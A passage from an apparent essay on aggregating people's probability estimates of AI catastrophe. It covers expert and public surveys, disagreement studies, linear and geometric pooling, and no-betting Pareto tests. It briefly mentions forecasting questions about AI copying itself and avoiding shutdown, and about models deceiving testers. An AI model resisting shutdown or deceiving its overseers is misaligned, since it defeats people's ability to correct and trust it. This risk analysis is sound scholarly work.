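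"Catastrophic" can also mean something much milder than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The threshold for "catastrophic" was, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so treating these answers as doom estimates would be a serious mistake.

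Most published figures also differ from the doom estimate in the AI gamble, which is the probability of catastrophe *if* someone builds advanced AI. A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 also accounts for the chance that nobody builds it by then. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds it by then, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do, would forecast 20%. Comparing that 20% with their acceptance threshold would make them look much more willing to build than they are.

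### What polls of the public measure

Pollsters rarely ask the public for a probability. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 30% said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said the companies should slow down. But people's concern depends on their values as well as on how likely they think a catastrophe is, so Ada could be very concerned about a 1% risk while Ben is only somewhat concerned about a 20% risk.

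Changes over time are ambiguous in the same way. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. Liberals may have raised their doom estimates, or they may now expect less benefit from AI and so resent the same risk more.

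A *Politico* poll of 2,064 American adults, also from September 2026, came closer to measuring estimates of the risk and tolerance for it in the same people. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In the same poll, 48% said AI was "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits.

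These totals imply that at least 11% of respondents supported a pause without rating the risk as significant or almost certain, and that at least 15% rated the risk as moderate or greater without supporting a pause. The second group didn't necessarily accept the risk, because 21% of respondents chose neither policy.

People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were more likely than Donald Trump's voters to see at least a moderate risk (70% against 60%) and to support a pause (58% against 44%). The difference in risk estimates could explain the difference in support for a pause, but so could a difference in values between the parties. The wording makes these causes harder to separate, because anyone who chose the pause also had to agree that AI was already good enough, which is a judgement about the size of the gain.

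### What opposing experts disagree about

Another way to separate beliefs from values is to study people's arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, which often features AI researchers and executives. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated premises on which their arguments depended.

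Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these as real conflicts and identified specific incompatible claims in 7,477 of them. They then separated *root* disagreements from those that would disappear if the two speakers resolved a root disagreement.

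| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (+6.4 to +16.9) |
| Forecast: what will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (+11.1 to +19.0) |
| Factual: what is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative: what is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |

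Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement. Speakers disputed values less often than one would expect from how often values came up. The remaining roots concerned definitions.

One pair is Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually and good AI systems will help contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks humanity cannot permanently control a superintelligence and would get no second chance. Koçak and colleagues say the two men's values do not clash, since both treat extinction as unacceptable.

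The method can detect disagreements about values when they are common. In the podcast's debates about AI companions, evaluative claims made up 33.4% of the disagreements, because guests differed about whether a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person. Evaluative claims made up a smaller share of the premises, but with only 65 opposed conclusions the difference was not statistically significant.

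The evidence comes from a single podcast. Its guests are not a representative sample, and the reasons they give in an interview may differ from the ones that persuaded them. Language models did the coding at every stage, although two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers. Guests left 42.5% of evaluative premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that silence about values could hide a conflict, but reply that their method recovers unstated premises.

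A more basic difficulty is that LeCun and Yampolskiy are arguing about how large the risk is, so they will naturally cite causes and forecasts. Ada and Ben would do the same in such an argument, and they too could both call extinction unacceptable while having very different thresholds for how much risk of it they would accept. Counting disagreements also doesn't show how much each one matters, since a single dispute about values could separate a threshold of 2% from one of 30%.

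### Eight weeks of argument

Koçak and colleagues support their conclusion with an earlier study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in which opponents did have time to question each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by the study's funder and people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

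Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate went from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

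The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, on average.

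Misunderstanding did not cause this, since the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Both also gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant tasks. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics generally started from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

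The sceptics' and concerned participants' doom estimates differed by a factor of more than 100 on one definition of catastrophe, but the two groups nearly agreed on another. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years.

It is not yet clear which group is the better guide. In an earlier tournament, 169 people forecast long-term risks and nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

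The 2023 study is good evidence that doom estimates can still differ enormously after long discussion. It is much weaker evidence that values matter little, because the researchers chose participants who disagreed about a probability and then asked what explained that disagreement. Some of the sceptics found their own low estimates alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Agreeing on the probability would not change the verdict of people with thresholds that low.

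### Do estimates explain tolerance?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closer to this question. Field asked 111 AI experts what they believed about AI and when, if ever, they wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be built. He defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The experts' beliefs formed two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that might escape control. Those in the first cluster tended to want AGI sooner. On a five-point scale, experts who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

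We would expect this if beliefs about risk determine how much risk people tolerate. But people who want AI for other reasons may also persuade themselves that it is safe. The correlations could also be modest. Field draws a link between two answers when their correlation is at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Only about 10% of the people he contacted replied, and he did not ask them what risk they would accept.

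The behaviour of AI companies' leaders is even harder to interpret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as giving a 20% probability of catastrophe, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as giving 10–25%. Amodei's company builds some of the most advanced AI systems in the world, but he and Elon Musk may both be developing AI despite considering the risk too high. The same paper reports that Musk takes part because he believes others would build superintelligence without him, and The Express Tribune lists both men among those calling for slower development.

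Differences in doom estimates are large enough to explain many disagreements about policy. Anyone with a threshold between 0.12% and 20% would accept the gamble at the median sceptic's final estimate and refuse it at the median concerned participant's. But Jones's thresholds vary just as much with the curvature of utility, so large differences in estimates don't show that values are unimportant. The evidence supports the claim that experts disagree about the size of the risk mainly because of causal beliefs and forecasts, but it does not yet establish that those beliefs and forecasts explain why people differ in how much risk they tolerate.

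No published survey seems to have asked the same people for both a doom estimate and the highest risk they would accept. Such a survey could describe one good outcome and one catastrophe in detail and ask for both numbers. It could then ask whether each person would make the same choice if they held the other side's estimate. Ada, for example, would switch, and Ben would not. The share of people who switched would measure how far estimates explain the disagreement.

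The survey would reveal people's thresholds but not their stakes, which depend on the common scale of utility. Separate aggregation needs the stakes as well.

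## Combining doom estimates into one probability

A government that had measured everyone's doom estimate would still have to combine the estimates into a single number before using them, usually by averaging. But two reasonable averages put Ada and Ben's society on opposite sides of its threshold. In some cases every average is badly wrong, because the estimates leave out the evidence behind them.

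### Two kinds of average

Linear pooling, which follows from the 2004 theorem, takes an average of people's probabilities, weighted by their belief weights. For each state, geometric pooling raises each person's probability to the power of their belief weight and multiplies the results. The products for all the states generally add up to less than one, so geometric pooling then divides each product by their total.

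With equal weights, the geometric average of Ada's 1% and Ben's 20% is √(0.01 × 0.20) = 0.045 for catastrophe, and the geometric average of their 99% and 80% is √(0.99 × 0.80) = 0.890 for no catastrophe. Dividing 0.045 by the total, 0.935, gives a doom estimate of 4.8%. With equal value weights, society builds if its estimate is below 6.7%, so it builds under this method but not under the arithmetic average, which gives 10.5%.

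| | Society's doom estimate | Expected gain from building | Belief weight Ada needs for society to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 10.5% | −2.30 | Above 70% |
| Geometric pooling | 4.8% | +1.13 | Above 39% |

Geometric pooling puts the combined estimate closer to Ada's because it works on odds. Her odds of catastrophe are 1 to 99 and Ben's are 1 to 4, and their geometric average is about 1 to 20. Her estimate is further from even odds than his on this scale, so it affects the result more.

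A very low estimate can greatly reduce the result of geometric pooling. Published doom estimates range from below 0.01% to above 95%. Linear pooling of 0.01% and 95% gives 47.5%, and geometric pooling gives 4.2%. If the lower estimate were 0.0001%, the linear result would hardly change, but the geometric result would fall to 0.4%. Few people could justify choosing one of those tiny figures over the other. An estimate of exactly zero makes the geometric result zero regardless of the other estimates, and some AI researchers do give zero in surveys.

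### Learning before or after averaging

The main argument for geometric pooling is that, when people agree on what a piece of evidence means, it gives the same result whether they update on the evidence before or after combining their estimates. Simple averaging does not. Suppose Ada and Ben agree that a certain warning sign in safety tests has a 50% chance of appearing if AI would end in catastrophe, and a 5% chance otherwise. If it appears, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence) multiplies their odds of catastrophe by ten. Ada goes from 1% to 9% and Ben from 20% to 71%, so their average is now 40%. But a society that had adopted their original average of 10.5% before applying Bayes' rule would be at 54%.

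The two figures differ because Ben had given the sign a 14% chance of appearing and Ada only 5.5%. Updating the old average raises Ben's weight from 50% to 72% because he made the better prediction, whereas averaging their updated estimates gives them equal weight again. Society could let the weights shift, but it would have to remember who had predicted what. Dietrich (2021) points out in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that weights that depend only on people's current preferences cannot solve the problem unless one person has all the belief weight. Geometric pooling avoids the problem because multiplying everyone's odds by ten also multiplies their geometric average by ten, so society ends up at 33% whether it averages or updates first.

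A society that pools estimates linearly can therefore abandon its own plans. Suppose a safeguard is worth buying only if the risk exceeds 50%. Before the tests, society would plan to buy it if the sign appeared. After the sign appeared, society would pool everyone's new estimates, get 40%, and cancel the purchase.

Others can exploit this. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) describe a company board split into two equal camps. One camp gives an anvil factory a two-thirds chance of success and a balloon factory one-third, and the other reverses the figures. Both camps think the factories' fortunes are independent, so both give a 5/9 chance that exactly one will succeed. For $20,000, a broker sells the board a bet that pays $37,000 if exactly one does. Then the anvil factory fails, so the bet will pay only if the balloon factory succeeds. The board's average probability for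 that is one half, so it willingly pays $18,000 for a second bet that returns $37,000 if the balloon factory fails. It has now spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whatever happens. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have sold the opposite second bet for the same profit, and the scheme would work even if she announced it in advance.

Geometric pooling protects the board by leading it to refuse the first bet. It gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of one quarter, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 50%, which is too low to justify the bet. But every board member had put that chance at 5/9. Russell and colleagues prove that when there are at least three states, no pooling rule that treats two people alike can both follow Bayes' rule and keep every probability on which they agree.

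### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich extends the argument from beliefs to preferences. He considers rules that give society a coherent set of preferences for every combination of individual preferences, and he asks for three things:

- When everyone learns the same fact, society's new preferences are its old ones, updated by Bayes' rule.
- If everyone has the same probabilities for everything, and everyone is indifferent between two acts, society is indifferent too.
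- Society's preferences never jump when individual preferences change only slightly.

If people's utilities are fixed and only their beliefs vary, a rule meets these conditions if and only if it combines utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities by a weighted geometric average. If utilities can vary too, the weights may depend on the utilities but not on the beliefs.

The second condition is weaker than the restricted Pareto condition, which applies whenever people agree on the odds of the acts they are comparing. Dietrich objects that people can agree on those odds for conflicting reasons. For example, some might be sure that Brexit harms the economy because they trust government advisers and think the advisers said so, while others might be equally sure because they distrust the advisers and think they denied it. He conjectures that any rule satisfying both his conditions and the restricted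 Pareto condition would have to use only one person's beliefs.

The theorem fails when there are exactly two states, as in the simple AI gamble. The only thing to learn then is which state is true, and linear pooling works correctly in that case. Adding a warning sign splits each state in two, giving four states, so the theorem applies again.

A government could also avoid the objection by averaging people's estimates linearly once and then updating the result itself without consulting anyone again. It would never break its plans, but its estimate would depend on when it consulted people. In the example, the estimate would be 54% if the government asked before the tests and 40% if it asked afterwards.

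### Irrelevant details

Geometric pooling also has a serious weakness, because its result depends on how finely we divide the states. Suppose that if AI turns out well, one of two companies will lead the industry. Ada is 90% sure it will be the first company, Ben is 90% sure it will be the second, and neither cares which it is. Splitting the good state accordingly gives Ada probabilities of 89.1% and 9.9%, and Ben 8% and 72%. Before rescaling, the geometric average for each half is 0.267, so the two halves total 0.534, compared with 0.890 for the undivided state. The figure for catastrophe is still 0.045, but rescaling now turns it into 7.7%, and society refuses to build AI because its members disagree about which company would lead the industry.

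Linear pooling gives 10.5% with or without the companies. Dietrich replies that an ideal agent would use the finest possible states from the start, and that real people tend to revise their probabilities when someone points out new possibilities, which would change a linear average too. That is true, but Ada and Ben have not revised their probabilities here. A government using geometric pooling would need a principle for choosing its list of states, and whoever drew up the list would have a good deal of power over the result.

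### When everyone is wrong together

Both kinds of pooling treat people's probabilities as opinions to balance against each other. Mongin's urn example shows what can go wrong. An urn contains black and white balls, with, say, one white ball in every hundred. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer who sees neither ball asks each of them how likely it is that an even number of the drawn balls, none or two, were white.

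Someone who has drawn a black ball will say there is a 99% chance that the number of white balls is even, since the other ball is probably black too. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say 1%, since the other ball is probably black. If both people say 1%, the observer can work out that both have drawn white. The number of white balls is then even, so the observer should put the probability at 100%.

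Mongin and Pivato call this *complementary ignorance* and show that it defeats the restricted Pareto condition as well as linear pooling. In their example, Alice and Bob will share the winnings from a bet on a card drawn from a pack with one joker. Alice privately learns that the card is not from a black suit, and Bob privately learns that it is not from a red suit. Each now gives the joker about a 4% chance. They agree on the odds and have the same interests, so both prefer to bet against the joker, even though their combined information proves that the card is the joker.

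AI companies could easily be in a similar position. Suppose AI would cause a catastrophe if and only if two safeguards were both flawed, and each independently has a 1% chance of being flawed. One laboratory discovers that the first safeguard is flawed, another discovers that the second is, and neither tells anyone. Each laboratory now puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%.

| State | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
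|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards flawed (catastrophe) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Only the first flawed | 99% | 0% | 49.5% | 0% |
| Only the second flawed | 0% | 99% | 49.5% | 0% |
| Neither flawed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the laboratories shared their evidence, both would put the probability of catastrophe at 100%. Geometric pooling gives the same answer when applied to the detailed states, because each laboratory has ruled out the states that the other still considers likely, leaving only catastrophe. But if a regulator asks only about "catastrophe or no catastrophe", both laboratories answer 1%, and the geometric average is also 1%.

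Even the detailed version works only because the laboratories are certain. Suppose each is 99% sure of the flaw it has found, still gives the other safeguard a 1% chance of being flawed, and has evidence independent of the other laboratory's. With their evidence combined, each flaw would be 99% likely and catastrophe 98% likely. Geometric pooling gives catastrophe a probability of only 25%, because for each safeguard it gives equal weight to the laboratory that found strong evidence of a flaw and the one that hasn't looked.

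Mongin and Pivato argue that the distinction between *priors*, the probabilities people hold before receiving private information, and later probabilities is partly a matter of convention, and that information has nearly always shaped the probabilities relevant to public decisions already. This is their answer to a defence someone might make of linear pooling, that it applies only to priors. In practice, the main question is whether the observer can work back from people's estimates to the evidence behind them. A regulator who receives two bare figures of 1% cannot do this without knowing how each laboratory arrived at its figure.

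### Settling values first

*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* shows how to combine people's utilities without committing society to any average of their beliefs. The method relies on events to which everyone assigns nearly the same probability. Ada and Ben may disagree about how warm it will be tomorrow, but both will give about a 10% chance that the sixth decimal place of the noon temperature is a 7. Their probabilities approach 10% as they consider later decimal places, provided their beliefs about the temperature are reasonably smooth. The paper calls such sequences of events *almost-objective*.

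Its main condition concerns only bets on these events. If everyone prefers one bet to another as the digits become more and more remote, society must not have the opposite preference. As long as there is some pair of lotteries that everyone ranks the same way, this condition makes society's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights. It doesn't constrain society's beliefs, because people's beliefs about AI, or even about the weather, don't affect how they rank bets on sufficiently remote digits.

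The same feature protects the condition from complementary ignorance. A laboratory that discovers a flaw in a safeguard will change its estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but it learns nothing about remote digits. So differences in people's evidence cannot produce misleading agreement about these bets.

A separate, optional condition on beliefs covers bets with the same two possible outcomes, such as a prize and no prize, when society and everyone in it rank those outcomes the same way. If everyone prefers one such bet to another, society must prefer it or be indifferent. For people who maximise expected utility, this again makes society's probabilities a weighted arithmetic average of theirs. It also brings back the problem of the two laboratories. Each laboratory would rather have a prize depend on a lottery with a 2% chance of winning than on both safeguards being flawed, so society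 would have to put the probability of catastrophe at 2% or less.

Ada and Ben's society can omit this condition. It would keep its 6.7% threshold, which depends only on utilities, and could adopt whatever doom estimate the evidence supports.

### Agreeing to disagree

In the urn example, the two people could correct their mistake by talking. When each hears the other say 1%, each realises that the other has drawn a white ball, and both move to 100%. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves more generally that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

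Suppose Ada and Ben started from the same prior, and that Ada's estimate of 1% and Ben's of 20% were common knowledge. Imagine an outsider who shares that prior and knows only what is common knowledge between them. The outsider doesn't know what evidence Ada has seen, but knows that it led her to 1%. The outsider's own estimate is an average over the possibilities for that evidence, and every one of them leads to 1%, so the average must be 1% too. The same reasoning about Ben gives 20%. The outsider cannot hold both estimates, so Ada and Ben cannot have started from the same prior if their estimates were common knowledge.

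One exchange of figures may not be enough to reach this point. Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of rounds, there is an example in which people still agree on a misleading probability at the end.

After the eight weeks of debate in 2023, the median estimates of the sceptical and concerned groups were still 0.12% and 20%. If the participants reasoned perfectly and their estimates were common knowledge, the theorem implies that they began with different priors. This fits the groups' different starting assumptions about how the world changes. But people make mistakes in reasoning and may doubt that their opponents are competent or sincere, so the theorem alone cannot prove that different priors caused the disagreement.

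A government's response should depend on why people disagree. If they have different evidence, it should get them to share it, and averaging their estimates is a poor substitute. If they have different priors, there may be no hidden evidence to find, and some kind of average is a reasonable compromise.

Russell and colleagues discuss a method that handles both cases. Society settles on a prior, perhaps an average of everyone's, and then updates it on everything that anybody knows. This gives the correct 100% for the two laboratories. In its simplest form, though, the method uses only what people are certain of, so if everyone's doom estimate rose from 1% to 60% without anyone becoming certain of anything new, society's estimate wouldn't change. People also formed their views about AI over years of reading and argument, so it is hard to say what anyone's prior would be.

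Complete openness would not solve the problem with the ex ante Pareto principle either. Mongin and Pivato describe work that applies the principle only when it is common knowledge that everyone prefers an act. If society also respects statewise dominance, this restricted principle still requires people to have the same priors about the events that can be common knowledge.

### Whose estimates should count

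Brandl's symmetry condition gives equal weight to everyone's beliefs as well as their values. A society could keep symmetry for values and drop it for beliefs, but it would then have to decide who is a good judge of the risk, and every obvious candidate has a drawback.

Superforecasters have the best claim to general accuracy, but their record comes from questions that resolve within a few years, and domain experts have done about as well on those. AI researchers know more about the systems, but the probability of catastrophe also depends on how governments, companies and the public would respond, and skill in training AI models doesn't guarantee insight into those responses. People also choose careers partly because of their beliefs. Someone who thought AI was bound to be a disaster might never have entered the field, and someone who joined a safety team probably already thought the risk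 was serious.

AI developers' estimates are the hardest to weight, because developers may know about flaws that nobody else has discovered but also stand to make a great deal of money. Giving their estimates less weight reduces the bias but also discards information. It is better to separate their evidence from their conclusions. A regulator could require a company to disclose test results and incidents, and give little or no weight to the company's own estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In the two-laboratory case, this would reveal the danger, which no weighting of the estimates could do because both laboratories gave 1%.

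The public should get full value weight, but an estimate isn't strong evidence just because many people give it. If nine people adopt Ben's 20% after reading his blog, an equally weighted linear average of all eleven estimates rises from 10.5% to about 18%, though nobody has learned anything about AI. Belief weights should therefore depend on how independent people's estimates are as well as how accurate they tend to be.

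### The incentive to exaggerate

People who know how society will use their estimates may not report them honestly. Ben wants society to build AI, but linear pooling of honest answers leads it to refuse. If he said 12% instead of 20%, the average would be 6.5% and society would build. It would then be doing what both Ada and Ben want, but based on a probability that neither of them believes.

Lying also works in the other direction. Cleo and Dev both oppose building, with doom estimates of 5% and 1%, but their society would build because its average of 3% is below its threshold of 3.4%. Cleo could prevent this by reporting 6%, which would raise the average to 3.5%.

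Linear pooling at least limits each person's influence to their weight, so one person in an equally weighted group of 100 can move the result by at most one percentage point. Under geometric pooling, a single report of zero makes the group's estimate zero, and a single report of 100% makes it 100%. If one person reports zero and another reports 100%, the result is undefined. A government could forbid reports outside some range, such as 0.1% to 99.9%, but the choice of limits would then affect the result.

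Forecasting tournaments discourage lying by scoring people on what actually happens. A common penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Someone who believes 20% and reports *r* expects a penalty of

0.2(1 − *r*)² + 0.8*r*²,

which is smallest when *r* is 20%. For AI catastrophe this breaks down just as bets do, because nobody could settle the score after extinction or if society refused to build. Scores can reward honesty on nearer questions, such as whether a model will deceive its testers by next year, and a government could use those scores to set belief weights. But a forecaster with strong views about AI might answer the near questions honestly to gain influence, and then exaggerate on the one that decides policy.

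### Experts for probabilities, representatives for values

Separate aggregation suggests having an expert body estimate the risk and a representative body, such as a parliament or a randomly selected citizens' assembly, decide how much is acceptable. In Ada and Ben's society, the representatives would arrive at a limit of 6.7% and the experts would say whether the risk was above or below it.

Climate policy works roughly like this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, assesses the science and expresses probabilities in agreed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66%. Governments decide on emission targets, but they also approve the wording of the panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, so the separation is incomplete. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which reviews the evidence for governments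 without recommending policies. Its first edition, in 2025, described experts as divided over how likely humans are to lose control of AI, and didn't combine their views into one probability.

An expert body that published a probability would face the same temptation as Cleo. If its members knew that the threshold was 6.7% and privately opposed building, they could easily report 7% when their honest estimate was 6%. Representatives who saw the estimate first could choose a threshold to get the answer they wanted. To prevent this, each body could commit to its figure before seeing the other's, but this would work only once per decision.

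The experts would also have to publish their evidence and reasoning along with their probability. If expert bodies in two countries shared only their probabilities, they could reassure each other with matching estimates of 1% even though each held half of the proof that catastrophe was certain.

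## Testing whether an agreement is only a bet

A government that trusts no single estimate of the risk can still test whether an agreement depends on people disagreeing about the facts. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, economists developed tests to distinguish trades that share a risk from trades that only bet on it. None of the tests requires the government to choose one social probability. A race that two powers enter because each expects to win fails all of the tests, but they give different results for Ada and Ben.

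### The oil bet and the start-up

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares several trades. In one, Ann and Bill each have a dollar, and neither minds risk. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it doesn't. Each now expects $1.33 instead of $1. But there are only two dollars to share either way, so they couldn't both expect to gain if they agreed on the probability.

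The same equations describe two people swapping fruit, with apples and bananas in place of the two oil prices. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas, Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, and each starts with one apple and one banana. Nobody would question their swap, because there is nothing wrong with having different tastes, whereas Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil.

Differences in belief can also be harmless. Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 30% and provides the million in return for half the profit. He stands to gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million, so he would invest at any chance above about 18%. Agnes risks nothing, so she would take the deal at any chance above zero. The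 deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would still accept it if they agreed on any chance above about 18%.

To separate these cases, Gilboa and colleagues call a person *involved* in a change from act *g* to act *f* if there is at least one state in which that person cares which act society chose. Then *f* *no-betting Pareto dominates* *g* if two conditions hold:

1. Everyone involved prefers *f* to *g*, judging by their own beliefs.
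2. There is a single set of probabilities *p*₀ under which everyone involved would prefer *f*. That is, Σ*p*₀(*s*)*u*ᵢ(*f*(*s*)) > Σ*p*₀(*s*)*u*ᵢ(*g*(*s*)) for each involved person *i*, adding up over the states *s*.

Nobody has to believe *p*₀, and it need not lie between the beliefs people hold. Gilboa and colleagues argue that when people disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and all of them might be. An official can therefore check the second condition without knowing anyone's probabilities, which helps with AI risk because people's estimates of doom are hard to measure.

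### Two ways to recognise a bet

The second condition refers to beliefs that may belong to nobody, but an equivalent condition mentions no beliefs at all. Give each involved person a weight *λ*ᵢ of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one. The second condition holds if and only if, for *every* choice of weights, there is at least one state *s* in which

Σ*λ*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*f*(*s*)) > Σ*λ*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*g*(*s*)).

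To prove this, imagine a game in which one player picks a state and an opponent picks a person. The first player wins whatever that person would gain from *f* in that state. The second condition means that the first player can pick states with probabilities that make their expected winnings positive whichever person the opponent picks. By the minimax theorem, such probabilities exist exactly when, for any probabilities the opponent uses to pick a person, some state gives the first player positive expected winnings.

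With equal weights, the oil bet fails the test. In either state, one person gains a dollar and the other loses one, so the weighted gain is zero. The race fails by more, because the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 5, for a weighted gain of −2 whoever wins.

A second theorem explains why Gilboa and colleagues associate failure of the second condition with betting. It covers changes in people's wealth, and assumes that each person cares only about their own wealth and doesn't enjoy risk. When everyone involved prefers *f* to *g*, the second condition fails if and only if some schedule of payments *d*, adding up to zero in every state, works as a bet between them. The schedule works as a bet if, whatever riskless position each person starts from and whatever beliefs lead them to prefer *f* to *g*, there is some multiple *α* above zero for which everyone affected by the payments *αd* would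 want to accept them.

A bookmaker who knew people's utilities and saw them make such a trade could therefore sell them another bet and keep a small fee, without knowing their probabilities. By accepting the oil bet, for example, Ann shows that she thinks a high price is more likely than not, and Bill shows that he thinks the opposite. The bookmaker could not infer a disagreement from Agnes and Barry's deal, because two people with identical beliefs could have made it.

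### Why Ada and Ben pass

Ada and Ben pass the no-betting test, because both would build if they shared any doom estimate below 2%. The test is easy to pass, as the version with weights shows. In the state where AI would turn out well, both gain from building it, so their weighted gain is positive whatever the weights.

Any number of people who all prefer flourishing to life without AI also pass if they unanimously accept the gamble. People who dread extinction and unanimously refuse, as Cleo and Dev do, pass too, because refusing leaves everyone better off if AI would have ended in catastrophe. So when everyone ranks the three outcomes alike, the second condition never overturns a unanimous choice about the AI gamble.

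A gamble can pass a test designed to catch bets but fail under averaging. A bet moves a fixed amount of money around, so no state makes everyone richer. Successful AI would create something that both Ada and Ben want, so building it is more like founding a company than betting on oil. Averaging also takes account of how likely success is, whereas the no-betting test requires only that at least one probability of success would justify the gamble to everyone, even if the evidence is strongly against that probability.

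Gilboa and colleagues point out a related weakness. Any trade that fails the test will pass if we add a state in which it brings everyone "eternal bliss", because a shared belief can put nearly all the probability on that state. This works even if everyone considers bliss impossible.

Such a state is easy to imagine with AI. Suppose the race could also end with the winner sharing the benefits, so that both powers gain 10. Both put the chance of this at 1%, and each still expects to win if it doesn't happen. The race now passes the test, because both powers would want it if they were confident that the winner would share.

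Qu closes this loophole by requiring the hypothetical belief to keep every probability on which people already agree, so the chance of sharing must stay at 1%. The fairest way to divide the other 99% is to give each power an equal chance of winning, which leaves each with an expected loss of 1.98. To offset that loss, sharing would have to be worth more than 198 to each power, rather than 10. Ada and Ben still pass Qu's test, because Ada's own beliefs keep every probability on which the two agree and would lead both of them to build.

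Another loophole comes from approving a plan in stages. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, give an abstract example whose numbers could describe two powers that escalate from restraint to a limited race and then to a full one, each certain of winning:

| | If the first power would win | If the second power would win |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | First 0, second 0 | First 0, second 0 |
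| Limited race | First 2, second −3 | First −1, second 2 |
| Full race | First 4, second −4 | First −4, second 4 |

Both powers would want to move from restraint to a limited race if they both believed the first had a 35% chance of winning. Both would want to move from the limited race to a full one if they both put that chance at 65%. Each step therefore passes the test, but going straight from restraint to a full race fails, because the first power would want it only if its chance of winning were above 50%, and the second only if that chance were below 50%. Gayer and colleagues prove that steps that each pass can never add up to a bet when they only redistribute a fixed amount of wealth. That guarantee doesn't hold for an arms race, and regulators who approved AI development one stage at a time could end up approving a plan they would have rejected as a whole.

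### Gaining under everyone's beliefs

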